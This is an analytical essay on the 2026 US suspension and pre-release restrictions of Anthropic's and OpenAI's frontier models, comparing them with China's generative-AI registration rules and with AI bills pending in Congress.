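The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, criticized the letter for giving no details of the concern and said the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in the report. The company argued that recalling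 a model over such a narrow finding would, as a general standard, stop nearly all frontier releases.

The government gave a broader reason. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

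Most of the public technical evidence favours Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government may have had classified evidence it could not share. But a ban on foreigners is a poor way to fix a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could use the same technique.

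Some observers suspected a political motive for the order to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted the speculation and said Commerce could end it by publishing its reasons. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about such models in general, although OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own.

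### An export with nothing shipped

Export controls usually cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. A Fable 5 customer receives only answers, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. The export control bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bureau did not already have it.

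Another law firm, Mayer Brown, accepted that the fear of foreign military use had some factual basis, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) announced a letter in which two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria.

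Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. In his letter he mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

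The effects lasted longer than the 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to many of its partners, including those abroad.

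### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, went further and described the roughly 20 customers as approved by the administration.

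The model became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government may have caused only part of that delay, since OpenAI said it also phased the release because the model's abilities had jumped and tests could not cover every way of using it. The government may also have caused more than 13 days of delay if the talks had already held up the preview.

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI agreed to the limit because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, while the government worked out a repeatable process.

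The government argued that a limited release keeps hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states (Fortune, 2026). The delay also gave officials time to test the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did the testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026), but he did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the model became. The extra time probably helped somewhat, since British government testers had found ways around the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing.

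OpenAI's point about defenders is strongest for organisations outside the group of 20. A hospital's security team, for example, could not use GPT-5.6 to look for flaws for 13 days. Criminals could not use it either, but they could keep using whatever they already had. OpenAI had not named its partners when the preview began, so outsiders could not judge the selection.

### How voluntary the US process is

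OpenAI and a White House official gave conflicting accounts of how the preview ended. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, but the official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing or meetings are voluntary (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

The denial is consistent with the text of the June order, but it does not reflect the pressure on companies. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the order. OpenAI also received its request less than two weeks after the government forced a rival's model off the market.

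A simple calculation shows why a developer might agree. Suppose that cooperating costs 13 days of waiting, and that refusing carries a probability q of a 19-day suspension after launch. A day of suspension costs more than a day of waiting, because customers' products stop working. If it costs three times as much, refusing is worthwhile only when

q × 19 × 3 < 13, so q < 23%

After 12 June, few developers could have been confident that the risk was lower than that.

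The review process became somewhat more regular over the summer but no more open. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Participating companies can therefore prepare for a review, but their customers, foreign governments and a start-up training its first frontier model cannot. Google's staged release of Gemini 4 Carbon in the autumn followed the order's sequence, though Google attributed the wait to its own work on safeguards.

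### Registration in China

China's rule is in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Under these rules, a company does not need to register a model that it uses only internally or offers only to customers abroad.

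The developer first carries out its own security assessment. It then files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the local office passes them to the national office. The file also includes the terms of service, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions used to test the model.

A 2024 technical standard sets out what the assessment must cover. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Most of the risks concern what the model writes, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination or false information. The assessment has little in common with the American reviews, which mainly test for hacking ability.

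The Measures set no deadline for a decision, and companies generally allow several months. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and gave access to invited users. It opened the service to everyone 168 days later, on 31 August, when Ernie Bot was among the first services the regulator approved. Baidu spent most of that time waiting for the rules, which took effect only 16 days before the public launch. Approvals later became routine, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year (about 20 a month).

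Foreign companies have had more trouble. Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States on 28 October 2024. OpenAI, whose chatbot supplies some of the features elsewhere, does not serve China, so Apple needed a Chinese partner. Alibaba confirmed in February 2025 that it would provide the AI for iPhones there. In June the Financial Times reported that the two companies' applications had stalled at the regulator because of the trade dispute with the United States. Mainland Chinese customers still did not have Apple Intelligence in October 2025, a year after the American launch. The regulator was not responsible for the whole delay, because Apple spent part of that year finding a partner.

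### A standing rule and a case-by-case order

| Product and users | Cause | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, everyone outside the preview | US request | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5, selected US organisations | US export controls | 12 to 26 June 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5, all users | US export controls | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 |
| Ernie Bot, Chinese public | Chinese rules and approval | 16 March to 31 August 2023 | 168 |
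| Apple Intelligence, mainland China | Approval, partner and trade dispute | From 28 October 2024 | Over 365 |

The American delays were much shorter than the Chinese ones, and shorter than the 71 days that Europeans waited for the Claude 3 Opus app. But people had already begun to rely on Fable 5 when they lost access to it. A company that has built a product on a model suffers more from a sudden 19-day gap in access than from a launch 19 days late.

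A developer that knows about a review in advance can do other work at the same time. The delay it adds is then

added delay = max(0, R − P)

where R is the length of the review and P is the time that the remaining launch work would take anyway. If a review takes 30 days and the developer still has 25 days of work on servers, prices and translations, the review adds only 5 days. Nobody at Anthropic could plan around the letter of 12 June, so P was zero and all 19 days counted.

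Case-by-case orders affect fewer models, however. If officials suspended one model in ten for 19 days, the average delay would be 1.9 days per model, compared with 5 days in the example of a standing rule. A government that wants the lowest average delay could therefore prefer occasional orders, but a business that depends on a particular model would probably prefer the rule.

A standing rule makes a review predictable only if it sets a deadline. China's rule sets none, and Apple's experience suggests that an unrelated dispute can hold up an application. The American order of 2 June limits the government's first look at a model to 30 days, but leaves companies unsure what will happen if they refuse.

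The two approaches also affect foreigners differently. China's rule mostly keeps foreign products from Chinese users, who can choose among hundreds of registered services. The American controls cut off foreign users of an American product, including security teams in allied countries that had no equally good alternative. During the GPT-5.6 preview, foreigners waited along with nearly all Americans.

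A standing rule gives evaluators a known testing period and lets them hire staff and prepare tests beforehand. The June letter led to a quick fix for one reported weakness, and Anthropic says CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The letter also drew Anthropic's safety staff into more than two weeks of negotiations over a technique that exposed no special ability. A case-by-case order can still respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, which is a good reason to keep an emergency power alongside a regular review.

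### The bills before Congress in December 2026

On the day of the letter, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to single companies. Kessler replied to a Republican critic that more regulation does not mean more national security.

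*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
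| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Government safety standards, with a power to block |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block |

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as, in effect, formalizing what the Trump administration already does. That description fits the GPT-5.6 preview fairly well, but the June order at least formally leaves companies a choice, which the bill would remove.

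The delay from compulsory approval would depend heavily on the regulator's capacity. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together released an average of 47 language models a year between 2018 and 2026. If every one needed a 30-day review, the regulator would have about four reviews under way at any time (47 × 30 / 365). If only a quarter were advanced enough to need approval, it would have about one. With too few evaluators, models would queue, and a developer would have to wait for its competitors' reviews as well as its own. Outside evaluators could shorten the queue, provided enough of them are competent and independent of the developers.

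The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it, so a review could slow the company's research as well as its sales. CAISI could also require limits on how fast a company's models improve. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

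The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that relied on audits, incident reports and duties that grow with a developer's size. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, though he and Trahan are still talking. Because the revised version has no binding federal standards, it would probably delay ordinary releases the least.

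The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the regular reviews would begin around January 2029. The executive branch is moving faster. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.
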